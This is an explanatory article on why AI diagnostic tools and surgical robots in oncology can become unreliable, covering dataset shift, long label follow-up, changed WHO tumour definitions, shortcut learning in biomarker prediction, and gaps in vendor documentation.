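# Reliability risks when AI and robots assist in cancer diagnosis: old training data, unfamiliar cancers and the clinician's judgement

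## How diagnostic systems learn from past cases, and how those cases go out of date

Computer-aided cancer diagnosis is the use of software to help clinicians find tumours and identify their type. The software analyses mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), CT and MRI scans, photographs of skin lesions, microscope slides of tissue and written records. Robots are used later, when a clinician must bring an instrument to a suspicious spot and remove a sample for the laboratory. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had listed 1,016 devices that use artificial intelligence by March 2025.

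Older decision-support programs followed rules written by experts, so a doctor who doubted the output could look up the rule behind it. Machine-learning systems have no such rules to look up. In *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, Challen (2019) explained to clinicians that these systems' behaviour depends on their data, and that they are less accurate when the data do not adequately represent the patient. The data always come from past cases. Scanners, patients and even the names of diseases change after developers finish collecting data, but the software usually stays the same until someone updates it.

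### From labelled images to an alarm

Training starts from a collection of images, each with a diagnosis, or "label". Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the aim as estimating P(Y|X), the probability of diagnosis Y given image X. The usual tool is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. For each training image, the program computes a score with the current weights, compares it with the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the collection, most cancers score higher than most healthy cases. Nobody describes a tumour to the network, so it picks up whatever in the images goes along with the label. That could be the ragged edge of a mass or a trace left by a particular scanner. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* discusses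 the second possibility as shortcut learning.

Developers normally split the collection into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights, the validation set to check during training whether the network has begun to memorise the training cases, and the test set, held back until the end, to measure performance on unseen images. Castro and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the final measurement. Teams reuse the same test set over many rounds of development, so information about it leaks into the design. The test cases also come from the same collection as the training cases, and may look quite unlike patients at another hospital. Once the system is in a clinic, new patients arrive without a confirmed diagnosis, so nobody can count its errors straight away.

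What a diagnostic system learns depends on where its labels came from. A biopsy label for melanoma records what the laboratory found in the tissue, while a label such as "suspicious", which a dermatologist gives after looking at the skin, records an opinion. A system trained on such opinions learns to reproduce them. Doctors only biopsy lesions that already worry them, so, as Castro and colleagues point out, a collection with biopsy labels does not represent pigmented lesions in general. Labels can also be wrong. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment*, a review of gynaecological cancers, notes that a network can learn the wrong pattern if someone has labelled benign lesions as malignant.

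The trained network turns a new image into a score. Software can use scores to rank a worklist, with the most suspicious cases on top, or to choose between several diagnoses. To flag a case, it needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Google's mammography system works this way. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes its three neural networks, which together locate suspicious regions and produce a probability of cancer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated the system in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They caution that its score was not perfectly calibrated as a probability of disease, so a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of cancer. People choose the threshold and can change it without changing the network's weights. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags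 more healthy women. Kelly and colleagues chose to favour finding cancers and accept more false alarms.

### What robots do

Unlike a classifier, which interprets images, a surgical robot moves instruments. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023 by their autonomy. At level 1, the surgeon controls every movement and the robot adds steadiness and reach. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of cleared robots are at this level, and 6% have reached level 3, where the robot carries out a task by itself under a surgeon's supervision. *Surgery 4.0* gives the example of orthopaedic robots that follow a plan to mill bone. The surgeon approves a plan made from earlier images, someone aligns it with the patient's actual anatomy, and the robot then executes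 it.

Surgeons also increasingly use robots for biopsies (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025, *At the cutting edge*). A person or software chooses the target, usually from an earlier image, and the robot is precise only relative to that target. If the target is off, even a very precise robot samples healthy tissue, and the pathologist correctly reports no cancer in the sample.

### What an alarm is worth

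A few standard measures describe how good an alarm is. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on the past mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services of the British National Health Service and checked who had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Scaled down to 1,000 women and rounded, their results look like this:

| | Cancer within 39 months | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
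| Alarm | 9 | 56 | 65 |
| No alarm | 8 | 927 | 935 |
| Total | 17 | 983 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the system flags, here 9 of 17 (54.1% in the unrounded data). Specificity is the share of cancer-free women it does not flag, here 927 of 983 (94.3%). The recall rate is the share of screened women the service calls back for further tests. It would be 6.5% if every alarm led to a recall. The human readers at the same services recalled 4.0% and found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women.

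The sensitivity of 54% is low mostly because of which cancers were counted. The total of 17 includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, and cancers found only at the next round three years later. The software flagged about a quarter of the cancers in each of these two groups. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers found in the original screening round, the same software at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 91.3%. Comparing two products on sensitivity therefore requires knowing which cancers each study counted.

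The likelihood ratio combines sensitivity and specificity into the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of cancer. For an alarm it is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity): 0.541 / 0.057, or about 9.5. For a silent result it is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity: 0.459 / 0.943, or about 0.49. Bayes' rule then takes a very simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Before the mammogram, the odds of cancer in this group are 17 to 983, or roughly 1 to 58. An alarm multiplies the odds by 9.5, to about 1 to 6. That is a probability of 14%, which matches the 9 cancers among 65 alarms in the table. Without an alarm, the odds fall to about 1 to 120. Six in seven alarms are false, even though the specificity is above 94%, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer.

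### When the past stops matching the present

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used computer alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean, and the system had begun to give false alarms. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) opened *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* with this case; one of them chaired the committee that made the decision. Researchers already had a theory of such failures, and both Castro and Challen had written about them in medicine two years earlier. The letter, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, turned the theory into a checklist for clinicians.

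The checklist sorts the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology (a new scanner, new record software), changes in population and setting (different patients, new treatments, a change in how common the disease is) and changes in behaviour (new billing incentives, new habits in the clinic, renamed diseases). It also sets out who should respond to each change and how. When a professional society redefines a disease, for example, clinicians flag every system that the change might affect, the hospital's AI committee retests those systems, and the developers will probably have to retrain them. The behavioural changes include how clinicians respond to the software itself. Radiologists who relied too heavily on an earlier generation of mammography software, for example, became worse at spotting disease.

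Guan and colleagues give the idea its current mathematical form. They start from the joint distribution P(X,Y), which records how often each combination of findings and diagnosis occurs, and define a shift as any change in it. This is wider than the 2021 definition, under which a shift exists only where the system performs worse. As *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* sets out, one can split the joint distribution in two ways:

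P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Each factor can change, and the consequences depend on which one does.

Changed inputs, or "covariate shift", means that P(X) differs while P(Y|X) stays the same. The images look different, but a given image would still deserve the same diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as the common causes. Skin markings can also change the images. Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma classifier on the same lesions before and after the skin was marked with a surgical marker. Its specificity differed by up to 40%, although the correct diagnoses had not changed, as Finlayson and colleagues report in the supplement to their letter. A system can fail even when the true P(Y|X) stays the same because the network has only an estimate of it, fitted to the training images. Castro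 and colleagues stress that this estimate is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of variation missing from those images.

Changed frequency of disease, or "label shift", means that P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same, so cancers become more or less common but look the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* shows how large the differences in frequency can be. In its test cases, 36 of 78 masses were malignant at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a third collection. The likelihood ratio compares how often a result occurs in cancer with how often it occurs without cancer, so a pure change in frequency doesn't affect it and changes only the odds of cancer before the test. Suppose a test has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 at both universities. A positive result would then mean an 89% chance of malignancy at Duke and 77% at Emory.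 A clinician who knows the local frequency can calculate this correction by hand. Real sites rarely differ only in frequency, though. The Emory patients were also younger than those at Duke and more of them were Black, and all the models in the study performed worse when they moved between institutions.

When the same findings come to mean a different diagnosis, P(Y|X), the probability of a diagnosis given the findings, changes. Guan and colleagues call this "concept shift"; when the cause is a redrawn disease category, "definition change" is a plainer name. For example, a system might grade endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb) from tissue slides. Pathologists already disagree about these grades, so the training labels are inconsistent. If a new rule moved some tumours from one grade to another, the slides would look the same and the system would keep assigning the old grade.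 Castro and colleagues see no clear technical solution for such cases when nobody knows how the labelling changed. People may have to relabel at least part of the data.

The fourth kind is a disease missing from the training labels. A classifier trained only on the labels "melanoma" and "benign mole" cannot return "Merkel cell carcinoma", a rare skin cancer of a different type. It will return one of its two labels, possibly with a high score. Guan and colleagues define an extreme input as one that occurs in current practice but lies outside the support of the training distribution, meaning the range of cases that the training data could have produced. Papers call such a case "out-of-distribution". But if the rare cancer closely resembles a mole, its image falls well within the training range and only the correct label is missing, which makes this version the hardest to notice.

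In practice, different kinds of shift occur together, and a remedy for one can fail on another. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that methods which compensate well for a new scanner fail when the frequency of disease has changed, and argues for identifying the type of shift before treating it. Some shifts do no harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* cites a large series of real chest X-rays in which signs of drift in the images and outputs did not correspond to changes in the system's performance. Still, systems usually perform somewhat worse on new data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on external data. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC, the probability that a system scores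 a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

### Four things that can be out of date

When someone calls a diagnostic system outdated, it helps to ask whether they mean its images, its diagnoses, its threshold or, with a robot, its map.

If the training images are old, the system's scores become unreliable, perhaps only for patients scanned on a new machine. Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can correct for moderate drift, but that a substantial change in how a hospital makes its images may require retraining.

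Outdated diagnoses in the training data are harder to detect, because the images may look current and the system may still do very well on its original test set, where the labels follow the same old definitions. Moving the decision threshold does not help, because it still separates the wrong categories.

An outdated threshold is the mildest of these faults, because the system still ranks patients sensibly but flags too many or too few of them. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models for kidney injury in which the ranking held steady while the predicted probabilities increasingly differed from patients' actual outcomes. Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem in London, where a threshold based on 2016 data led to too many women being recalled in 2023. Recalibration, which resets the threshold using recent local cases, can often fix this without retraining.

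A robot for lung biopsy steers by a CT scan of the patient taken before the procedure. The lung changes shape with breathing and under anaesthesia, so the nodule may no longer lie where the scan shows it, a gap specialists call CT-to-body divergence. The needle can therefore miss even when the scan is recent and the software's training data is flawless. Only a new image, taken while the patient is on the table, can show the operator where the nodule is now.

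## Finding out what a system was trained on and when

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system usually has to rely on the developer's description of the training data. It should check that description item by item, because each item predicts a particular kind of failure.

| What to find out | What may go wrong if the local clinic differs |
|---|---|
| Dates of the images | Scores and threshold suit older equipment and older clinical habits |
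| Scanner models and software versions | Too many or too few alarms on machines missing from the data |
| Hospitals and countries | Accuracy drops at sites with other patients or other ways of working |
| Ages, ethnic groups and, for mammograms, breast density | The system misses cancers in a small group while its average stays high |
| Excluded cases | The software rejects such patients, or gives answers that nobody has tested |
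| How doctors confirmed the diagnosis | The system reproduces a reader's opinion, a laboratory test's errors or a superseded disease category |
| Length of follow-up | Undetected cancers count as healthy, so the system learns to give similar ones low scores |

A buyer needs separate dates for the training data, the test data and the data used to set the threshold. Kelly and colleagues describe the training collection for Google's mammography system as deliberately broad, with a range of regions, screening sites, scanner makers and imaging protocols. This breadth is encouraging, but a hospital with a new scanner would still want to know how many of the images came from that scanner model.

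A brochure that names only the manufacturer of the imaging machines is not specific enough, because a system's results can differ between models from the same company. In the retrospective study, Google's system flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those imaged on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions. The newer machine produced 4,692 of the mammograms and the older one 77,840.

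For each age and ethnic group, the useful figure is the number of cancers. The same study included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, only 21 of whom had cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their estimate applies to testing, not to how many cases a group needs in the training data.

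Exclusions are easy to overlook and can affect many patients. Google's system does not process mammograms of women with breast implants, or examinations with more or fewer than the standard four views. When Kelly and colleagues ran it on new patients at 12 London sites, their analysis covered 9,266 of 10,878 cases, so the reported accuracy does not apply to the other 15%.

Developers can exclude images from training data only if they can identify them. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) examined 808,585 images from OPTIMAM, the British database that also supplied the images for the Google study. In 7,134 of them, an implant or other medical device caused bright areas, but only 40.9% of those carried the electronic tag for a breast implant. Some of the rest may show devices to which that tag does not apply, but a developer who relies on the tag alone to remove images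 of implants will probably leave some in the training set.

The diagnoses in training data often come from several sources. The developers of Vara, a commercial mammography system, took labels from radiology reports, marks on the images and biopsies, and used later screening rounds to confirm the normal cases, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A buyer would want to know how many of the labels came from biopsies.

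Laboratory tests can also disagree. Some bowel tumours have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. Laboratories can test for it with protein stains or with several genetic tests. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, cites work by Nowak and colleagues in which software agreed less well with one of the genetic tests. The software may not have been wrong, because the two kinds of test measure different biological properties and sometimes disagree about the same tumour.

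### Why reliable labels are old

A mammogram can be labelled as cancer soon after screening, once a laboratory has examined a biopsy. Labelling one as healthy takes much longer, because a negative mammogram may have missed a tumour. The 39-month follow-up that Kelly and colleagues used ended in April 2018 for a woman screened in January 2015, and in March 2020 for one screened in December 2016. Developers who want such labels for training must wait that long before they can start, and then they have to build, test and sell the product. In London, the researchers counted eight years between the data used to tune Google's system and the patients in the prospective test.

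Labelling images after a shorter follow-up gives more recent data but less accurate labels. The retrospective study contained 2,001 cancers. The first screening round found 876, another 336 were found before the next round, and the next round found 789. If the researchers had stopped after the first round, they would have labelled the other 1,125 women healthy. Those errors would make up only about 1% of the healthy labels, but they would outnumber the correctly labelled cancers. A network trained on such labels would learn to give those women's images low scores.

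Even after a longer wait, some labels do not match what the image shows. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and still saw no abnormality in 82 of them. These women are correctly labelled as having cancer, but their images may give the network nothing to learn from. Software may still pick up some signs that people miss. Among the interval cancers that Google's system flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88%, far more often than guessing would.

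Requiring long follow-up also changes who is in the data. Kelly and colleagues replaced most women who had no later mammogram with women who had one. They acknowledge that this may have removed women whose social or economic circumstances keep them from attending regularly, so the data may represent the population less well, even though the outcomes are better confirmed.

Researchers balance recent images against long follow-up according to their question. In the London test, Kelly and colleagues followed women for three months, which was long enough to count cancers found at that screen but too short to count interval cancers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a Swiss study, used mammograms from 2022 and 2023 and counted interval cancers within one year. A sensible compromise for a developer is to train on older images with long follow-up, then check the threshold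 on recent images with short follow-up.

### How much developers disclose

Public documents rarely contain enough to answer the questions in the table. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and found 26 eligible studies, all published in 2019 or later. The women studied had enrolled between 2004 and 2023. Twenty-one studies named the product and its version, which a buyer needs to know to tell whether the results apply to the software on offer. Only three described the network's architecture, and only seven gave results by breast density. The second gap is more serious for a clinician because dense tissue can hide a tumour.

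Newer studies did not report higher accuracy than older ones, so a recent publication date is no substitute for knowing the dates of the data. It is just as important to know where the training data came from. Ciurescu and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.928 in four European studies and 0.840 in six studies from outside Europe and North America. Three of the four European studies tested systems developed on European data, so systems may perform best in the region their training data came from. The gap could equally reflect differences in products, reading practice or study design, and Ciurescu and colleagues warn against drawing a geographical conclusion from so few studies.

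Regulatory files contain even less detail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public documents for 903 devices listed by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%) and stated that there had been none for 218. For the other 180, they didn't indicate whether there had been one. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 145 had results or data by sex and 117 by age.

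*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The public summaries gave study locations for 18.4% of them and the participants' demographic characteristics for 4.5%. Reporting has since improved somewhat. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 included race or ethnicity.

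These audits cover all kinds of AI devices, most of them in radiology and many unrelated to cancer. They also deal mostly with the patients on whom manufacturers tested a device, and a manufacturer could describe all of those patients without disclosing anything about the training data.

European buyers have even less information. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices with the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology products against 55 questions. The median score was 29.1% and the best was 60.9%, with training data among the major gaps. The sample was small, and some vendors may have published more since. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (2026) lists proposals for EU device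 law to specify that users should learn what types of data went into training and validation. Meanwhile, a hospital can ask the vendor for the missing facts before signing a contract and test locally whatever the vendor leaves unanswered.

### When a network learns a shortcut

Even full documentation of the training data does not show whether the network relies on a shortcut, a feature that merely accompanies the diagnosis. Dawood, Minhas and colleagues looked for shortcuts in software that predicts biomarkers from microscope slides. These biomarkers are molecular properties of the tumour, such as gene mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally need a separate test to measure them, so software that could infer them from a routine slide would save time and money.

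Their paper, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026) gives the sample as 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The researchers measured accuracy across all patients, then within groups that shared a related feature, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only tumours with MSI. Software that detects a mutation itself should still be able to separate mutated from unmutated tumours within such a group. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that the researchers also used permutation testing. This generally means shuffling data at random to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

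The University of Warwick's March 2026 announcement, *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, reports that accuracy fell substantially within the groups. Part of this fall may not reflect shortcut learning, because tumours that share a feature look more alike and are harder to tell apart. A second comparison is harder to discount. On certain tasks the AI systems scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone scored about 75%. Pathologists already assign the grade, so the software improved on the information they had by about five percentage points.

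The researchers' main example is BRAF, a gene that is mutated in some colorectal cancers. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with MSI, and the software used this association to predict them. An invented example shows why that can look good on old data. Suppose a system recognises MSI perfectly, has no information about BRAF, and reports a BRAF mutation whenever a tumour has MSI. It meets 1,000 tumours in an old collection and 1,000 at a new hospital, where fewer of the MSI tumours carry the mutation:

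| | Old collection | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutations among 150 tumours with MSI | 75 | 15 |
| BRAF mutations among 850 tumours without MSI | 25 | 25 |
| Sensitivity for BRAF | 75 of 100 (75%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Specificity for BRAF | 825 of 900 (92%) | 825 of 960 (86%) |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 9.0 | 2.7 |

On the old collection, the system has an AUC of 0.83, which many people would call good. Within the 150 MSI tumours, however, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, because it gives them all the same answer. A test on all patients together would not show this. At the new hospital, the system recognises MSI as well as before, but the likelihood ratio of a BRAF alarm has fallen to less than a third of its earlier value. A change in frequency alone would not have affected the ratio, which fell because the link between MSI and BRAF mutations has weakened. Recalibration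 cannot fix this because the system has no basis for ranking one MSI tumour above another.

The mistake matters for patients because MSI and BRAF mutations point to different treatments. According to a passage from the paper quoted in The ASCO Post, a model that cannot tell them apart may have a high overall AUC and still lack clinical utility.

Developers can try to block a shortcut during training. According to the colorectal review, Bustos and colleagues identified the research project, the tissue spot and the glass slide as possible sources of bias, then used adversarial training, which penalises a network for relying on features that reveal where a sample came from. The method needs a record of each suspected feature, so poor documentation limits developers as well as buyers.

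A buyer can ask how the software performs within clinically relevant subgroups and how it compares with a simple baseline such as tumour grade. The Warwick researchers recommend both checks before routine use. Minhas says the study is "not a condemnation of AI in pathology", and the University of Warwick still sees a role for these systems in research, triage and supplementary decision support. Software that mostly tracks grade might still help prioritise urgent slides, but it should not be used to choose a patient's drug without a molecular test.

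## Checking that the system uses current disease definitions

If a disease definition changes after a system is trained, the system may give new patients the wrong name for their tumour, even if it reproduces all its training labels. An accuracy test that uses equally old labels will not reveal the problem.

The official names of brain tumours, for example, change often. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the international standard, and *The 2021 WHO Classification of Tumors of the Central Nervous System* (Louis, Perry and colleagues, 2021) lists versions from 1979, 1993, 2000, 2007, 2016 and 2021. With an eight-year gap like the one in Google's London test, a brain tumour system could easily be a version behind when a hospital installs it.

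### What "glioblastoma" used to include

Glioblastoma is the most common and most deadly of the gliomas, tumours that resemble the brain's supporting cells. Pathologists used to diagnose it by looking under the microscope for dead tissue and an abnormal growth of small blood vessels. According to *Upstaging and Downstaging in Gliomas*, this put two different diseases under one name. About 90% of the tumours had normal IDH genes ("IDH-wildtype") and about 10% had a mutation in one of them ("IDH-mutant"). *Principles in the Management of Glioblastoma* says the IDH-mutant tumours usually affect younger patients and have a significantly better prognosis.

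The 2016 edition of the WHO classification distinguished IDH-wildtype from IDH-mutant tumours but called both glioblastoma. Since 2021, only IDH-wildtype tumours are called glioblastoma. A tumour that looks identical under the microscope but has an IDH mutation is now called "astrocytoma, IDH-mutant", grade 4.

Other tumours moved in the opposite direction. Pathologists used to give some IDH-wildtype gliomas a lower grade because they look less aggressive under the microscope. Louis and colleagues explain that such a tumour now counts as a glioblastoma if it has any of three genetic features: a mutation in the TERT promoter (the DNA that controls the TERT gene), extra copies of the EGFR gene, or a gain of chromosome 7 together with a loss of chromosome 10. *Histopathological grading affects survival in patients with isocitrate dehydrogenase-wildtype gliomas* notes that the new edition came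 with a recommendation to treat these patients as having the more malignant disease.

Take an invented collection of 100 old slides labelled "glioblastoma", 10 of which come from IDH-mutant tumours. A system that calls all 100 glioblastoma agrees with every label, but by the 2021 definition it is wrong about 10 of them. Now add 60 invented slides with old labels for lower-grade gliomas, and suppose that 12 of these tumours count as glioblastomas today because of their genes. If the system reproduces all 160 labels, its results depend entirely on which definition the tester uses:

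| | Judged by the old labels | Judged by the 2021 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastomas in the collection | 100 | 102 |
| Glioblastomas the system finds | 100 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 88% |
| Other tumours in the collection | 60 | 58 |
| Other tumours the system calls glioblastoma | 0 | 10 |
| Specificity | 100% | 83% |

The number of glioblastomas hardly changes, so a hospital that only tracked how often the system gives this diagnosis wouldn't notice the errors. But ten patients, many of them probably young, would get a bleaker prognosis than they should, and twelve would hear that their tumour is less dangerous than it is. A local test wouldn't reveal these errors if it compared the system's diagnoses with the hospital's own old pathology reports.

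Changing the threshold will not separate the ten IDH-mutant tumours from the other ninety if the network has learned only the microscopic features used to make the old diagnosis. A network trained on IDH test results might detect subtler differences, but this requires IDH results for the training cases.

A quick first check is to read the list of diagnoses the system can return. The 2021 WHO classification no longer contains "anaplastic astrocytoma", "anaplastic oligodendroglioma" or "glioblastoma, IDH-mutant", so a system that returns any of these uses old categories. Grades in Roman numerals also suggest outdated definitions. The WHO switched to Arabic numerals partly because a reader can mistake II for III, which could affect treatment.

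A system whose list has no old names may still use old definitions, because "glioblastoma" appears in both editions with different meanings. The buyer should ask which edition the training labels follow, and whether the developer retested the tumours or just renamed the categories. Separate results for the tumours that changed category would also help, because there are too few of them to affect overall accuracy much.

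### What it takes to relabel old cases

Developers can update some old labels without looking at the tissue again. For example, they can replace "glioblastoma, IDH-mutant" in a 2018 report with the new name. But if the report reads only "glioblastoma", they can't tell from it which disease the patient had. To find the 10 mislabelled tumours in the invented collection, the developer would need the IDH status of all 100.

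This check requires somewhat less testing in older patients. Wesseling, Capper and colleagues (2025) write in *cIMPACT-NOW update 11* that, in practice, a negative protein stain for one particular IDH mutation is enough for patients over 55 whose tumour has the classic microscopic features and who had no earlier lower-grade glioma. Other patients may need DNA sequencing. The 2021 definition also excludes tumours with certain mutations in the H3 genes, although Wesseling and colleagues consider most H3 testing unnecessary for patients over 55 with tumours away from the midline of the brain. Gliomas with an old lower-grade label need different tests, because the developer has to look for the three genetic features that would make them glioblastomas.

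Sometimes the old tissue is no longer good enough to test. A sample report by Louis and colleagues describes an ependymoma, another type of brain tumour, whose preserved tissue yielded material too poor for sequencing and left too little for a different test. Pathologists add "NOS" (not otherwise specified) to such a diagnosis to warn that molecular information is missing, and "NEC" (not elsewhere classified) when the tests worked but the results fit no WHO category. A developer could make the same distinction in the training data. Cases with unknown IDH status should at least not go back into the collection labelled as confirmed glioblastomas.

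Hospitals can update the diagnoses in their own archives. *Reclassification of Glioblastoma Multiforme According to the 2021 World Health Organization Classification* describes how one institution re-evaluated tumours it had reported as glioblastoma under the 2016 rules. A hospital that wants to test a system needs cases re-evaluated in this way, because otherwise it is comparing one set of outdated diagnoses with another.

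In 2016 an international panel removed "carcinoma" from the name of a thyroid tumour that grows inside a capsule, does not invade its surroundings and very rarely spreads. It is now called "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features" (NIFTP). A system trained on earlier labels would call it cancer. Relabelling old cases is difficult because a pathologist must examine the tumour's whole border and find no invasion before making the diagnosis. If a digital archive holds only one or two slides per tumour, someone may have to go back to the stored tissue.

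### Definitions still in motion

Relabelled data can go out of date too. Between WHO editions, a group of specialists called cIMPACT-NOW publishes advice on diagnosing brain tumours. Nearly all the recommendations in its first seven updates went into the 2021 edition, some with changes, so newer updates are a reasonable guide to what may change next.

In update 11, Wesseling and colleagues narrow the use of the genetic features that the WHO had added four years earlier. They advise against diagnosing glioblastoma from a TERT promoter mutation alone if the tumour looks low-grade, because some of these tumours belong to a less aggressive group that often has this mutation. In patients under 40, they no longer accept extra copies of EGFR or the chromosome 7 and 10 changes as sufficient on their own, because other gliomas in this age group can also have them.

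These recommendations don't formally change the WHO definition. A system that applies the 2021 criteria literally would be correct under the official rules but wouldn't follow the newer advice. The hospital has to decide which standard the system should meet and test it against that standard.

### A classifier that gains new categories

Researchers in Heidelberg have built a classifier that sorts brain tumours using DNA methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on a tumour's DNA, rather than microscope images. This pattern comes partly from the type of cell in which the tumour began and partly from changes during its growth. The classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort the tumour using some of the measurements. It combines their results into a score for every reference class.

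*Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* explains how to interpret the scores of version 11, the first public release. That version had 91 classes, 82 for tumours and 9 for other tissue, and their scores always added up to 1. The proposed cut-off for a valid classification was 0.9. If one class reaches that score, the other 90 scores total at most 0.1, so no other class has a score close to it.

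Some laboratories use a cut-off of 0.84 instead. Louis and colleagues advise pathologists to be wary of any suggestion with a score below 0.84 and probably discard any below 0.50. Many laboratories report "no match" when even the best score is below 0.3. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* used the 0.3 and 0.84 cut-offs to sort 1,481 patients into three groups and study how long each group waited for a treatment decision.

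"No match" is a simple form of abstention and does not mean that the tumour is harmless. The sample may contain too little tumour tissue, or the tumour may be a low-grade diffuse glioma, which the method can struggle to classify. The classifier may also have no reference class for that type of tumour. The pathologist then has to rely on the microscope and genetic tests. Even a high score can be misleading. Because the scores must add up to 1, a tumour of a missing type could still get a high score for a class it resembles.

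The unmatched tumours helped researchers update the classifier. By October 2024, users around the world had run more than 160,000 profiles through the Heidelberg website, and many of those that users agreed to share fitted none of the 91 classes. The researchers drew maps that placed tumours with similar methylation close together, looked for clusters of unmatched cases, and checked them with genetic and clinical data. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting version 12.8, which has 184 subclasses and 7,495 reference profiles, compared with 2,801 profiles in version 11.

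The new version groups its subclasses into classes, families and superfamilies, and adds up the scores within each group. Suppose a tumour scores 0.55 for one subclass and 0.40 for another in the same family. Neither subclass reaches the 0.9 cut-off, but the family scores 0.95, and the family may be all the clinician needs to know. Sill and colleagues recommend applying the cut-off at the family level, and note that most subclasses currently have no direct consequences for treatment.

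The researchers then compared the two versions on 97,213 tumours that version 12.8 had scored at 0.7 or higher. Version 11 scored only 79,749 (82%) that high. The other 18% include newly defined tumour types, but also 2,128 glioblastomas of one established subtype, so part of the improvement comes from more reference cases rather than new categories. The comparison favours version 12.8 because the researchers used its scores to select the tumours and included its training data. The comparison therefore cannot be used to measure how often version 12.8 fails to classify a tumour.

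*Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* reports results for an independent series of 182 children with tumours at a specialist centre in a middle-income country. Version 12.8 of the classifier identified 19 samples as non-tumour tissue. Of the remaining 163, it assigned 135 (82.8%) to a tumour family with a score of at least 0.9, and 28 (17.2%) scored below that cut-off. The proportion below the cut-off may well be different in adults, because they get different tumours.

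New categories can change many results at once. In *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors*, researchers in Seoul compared version 12.5 with their own hospital's classifier, which used the 91 older classes. Version 12.5 gave 89 of 193 cases (46.1%) a new assignment, and 75 of those became a "match" or "likely match". Some of the changes may not come from the new categories, because the two classifiers also had different developers.

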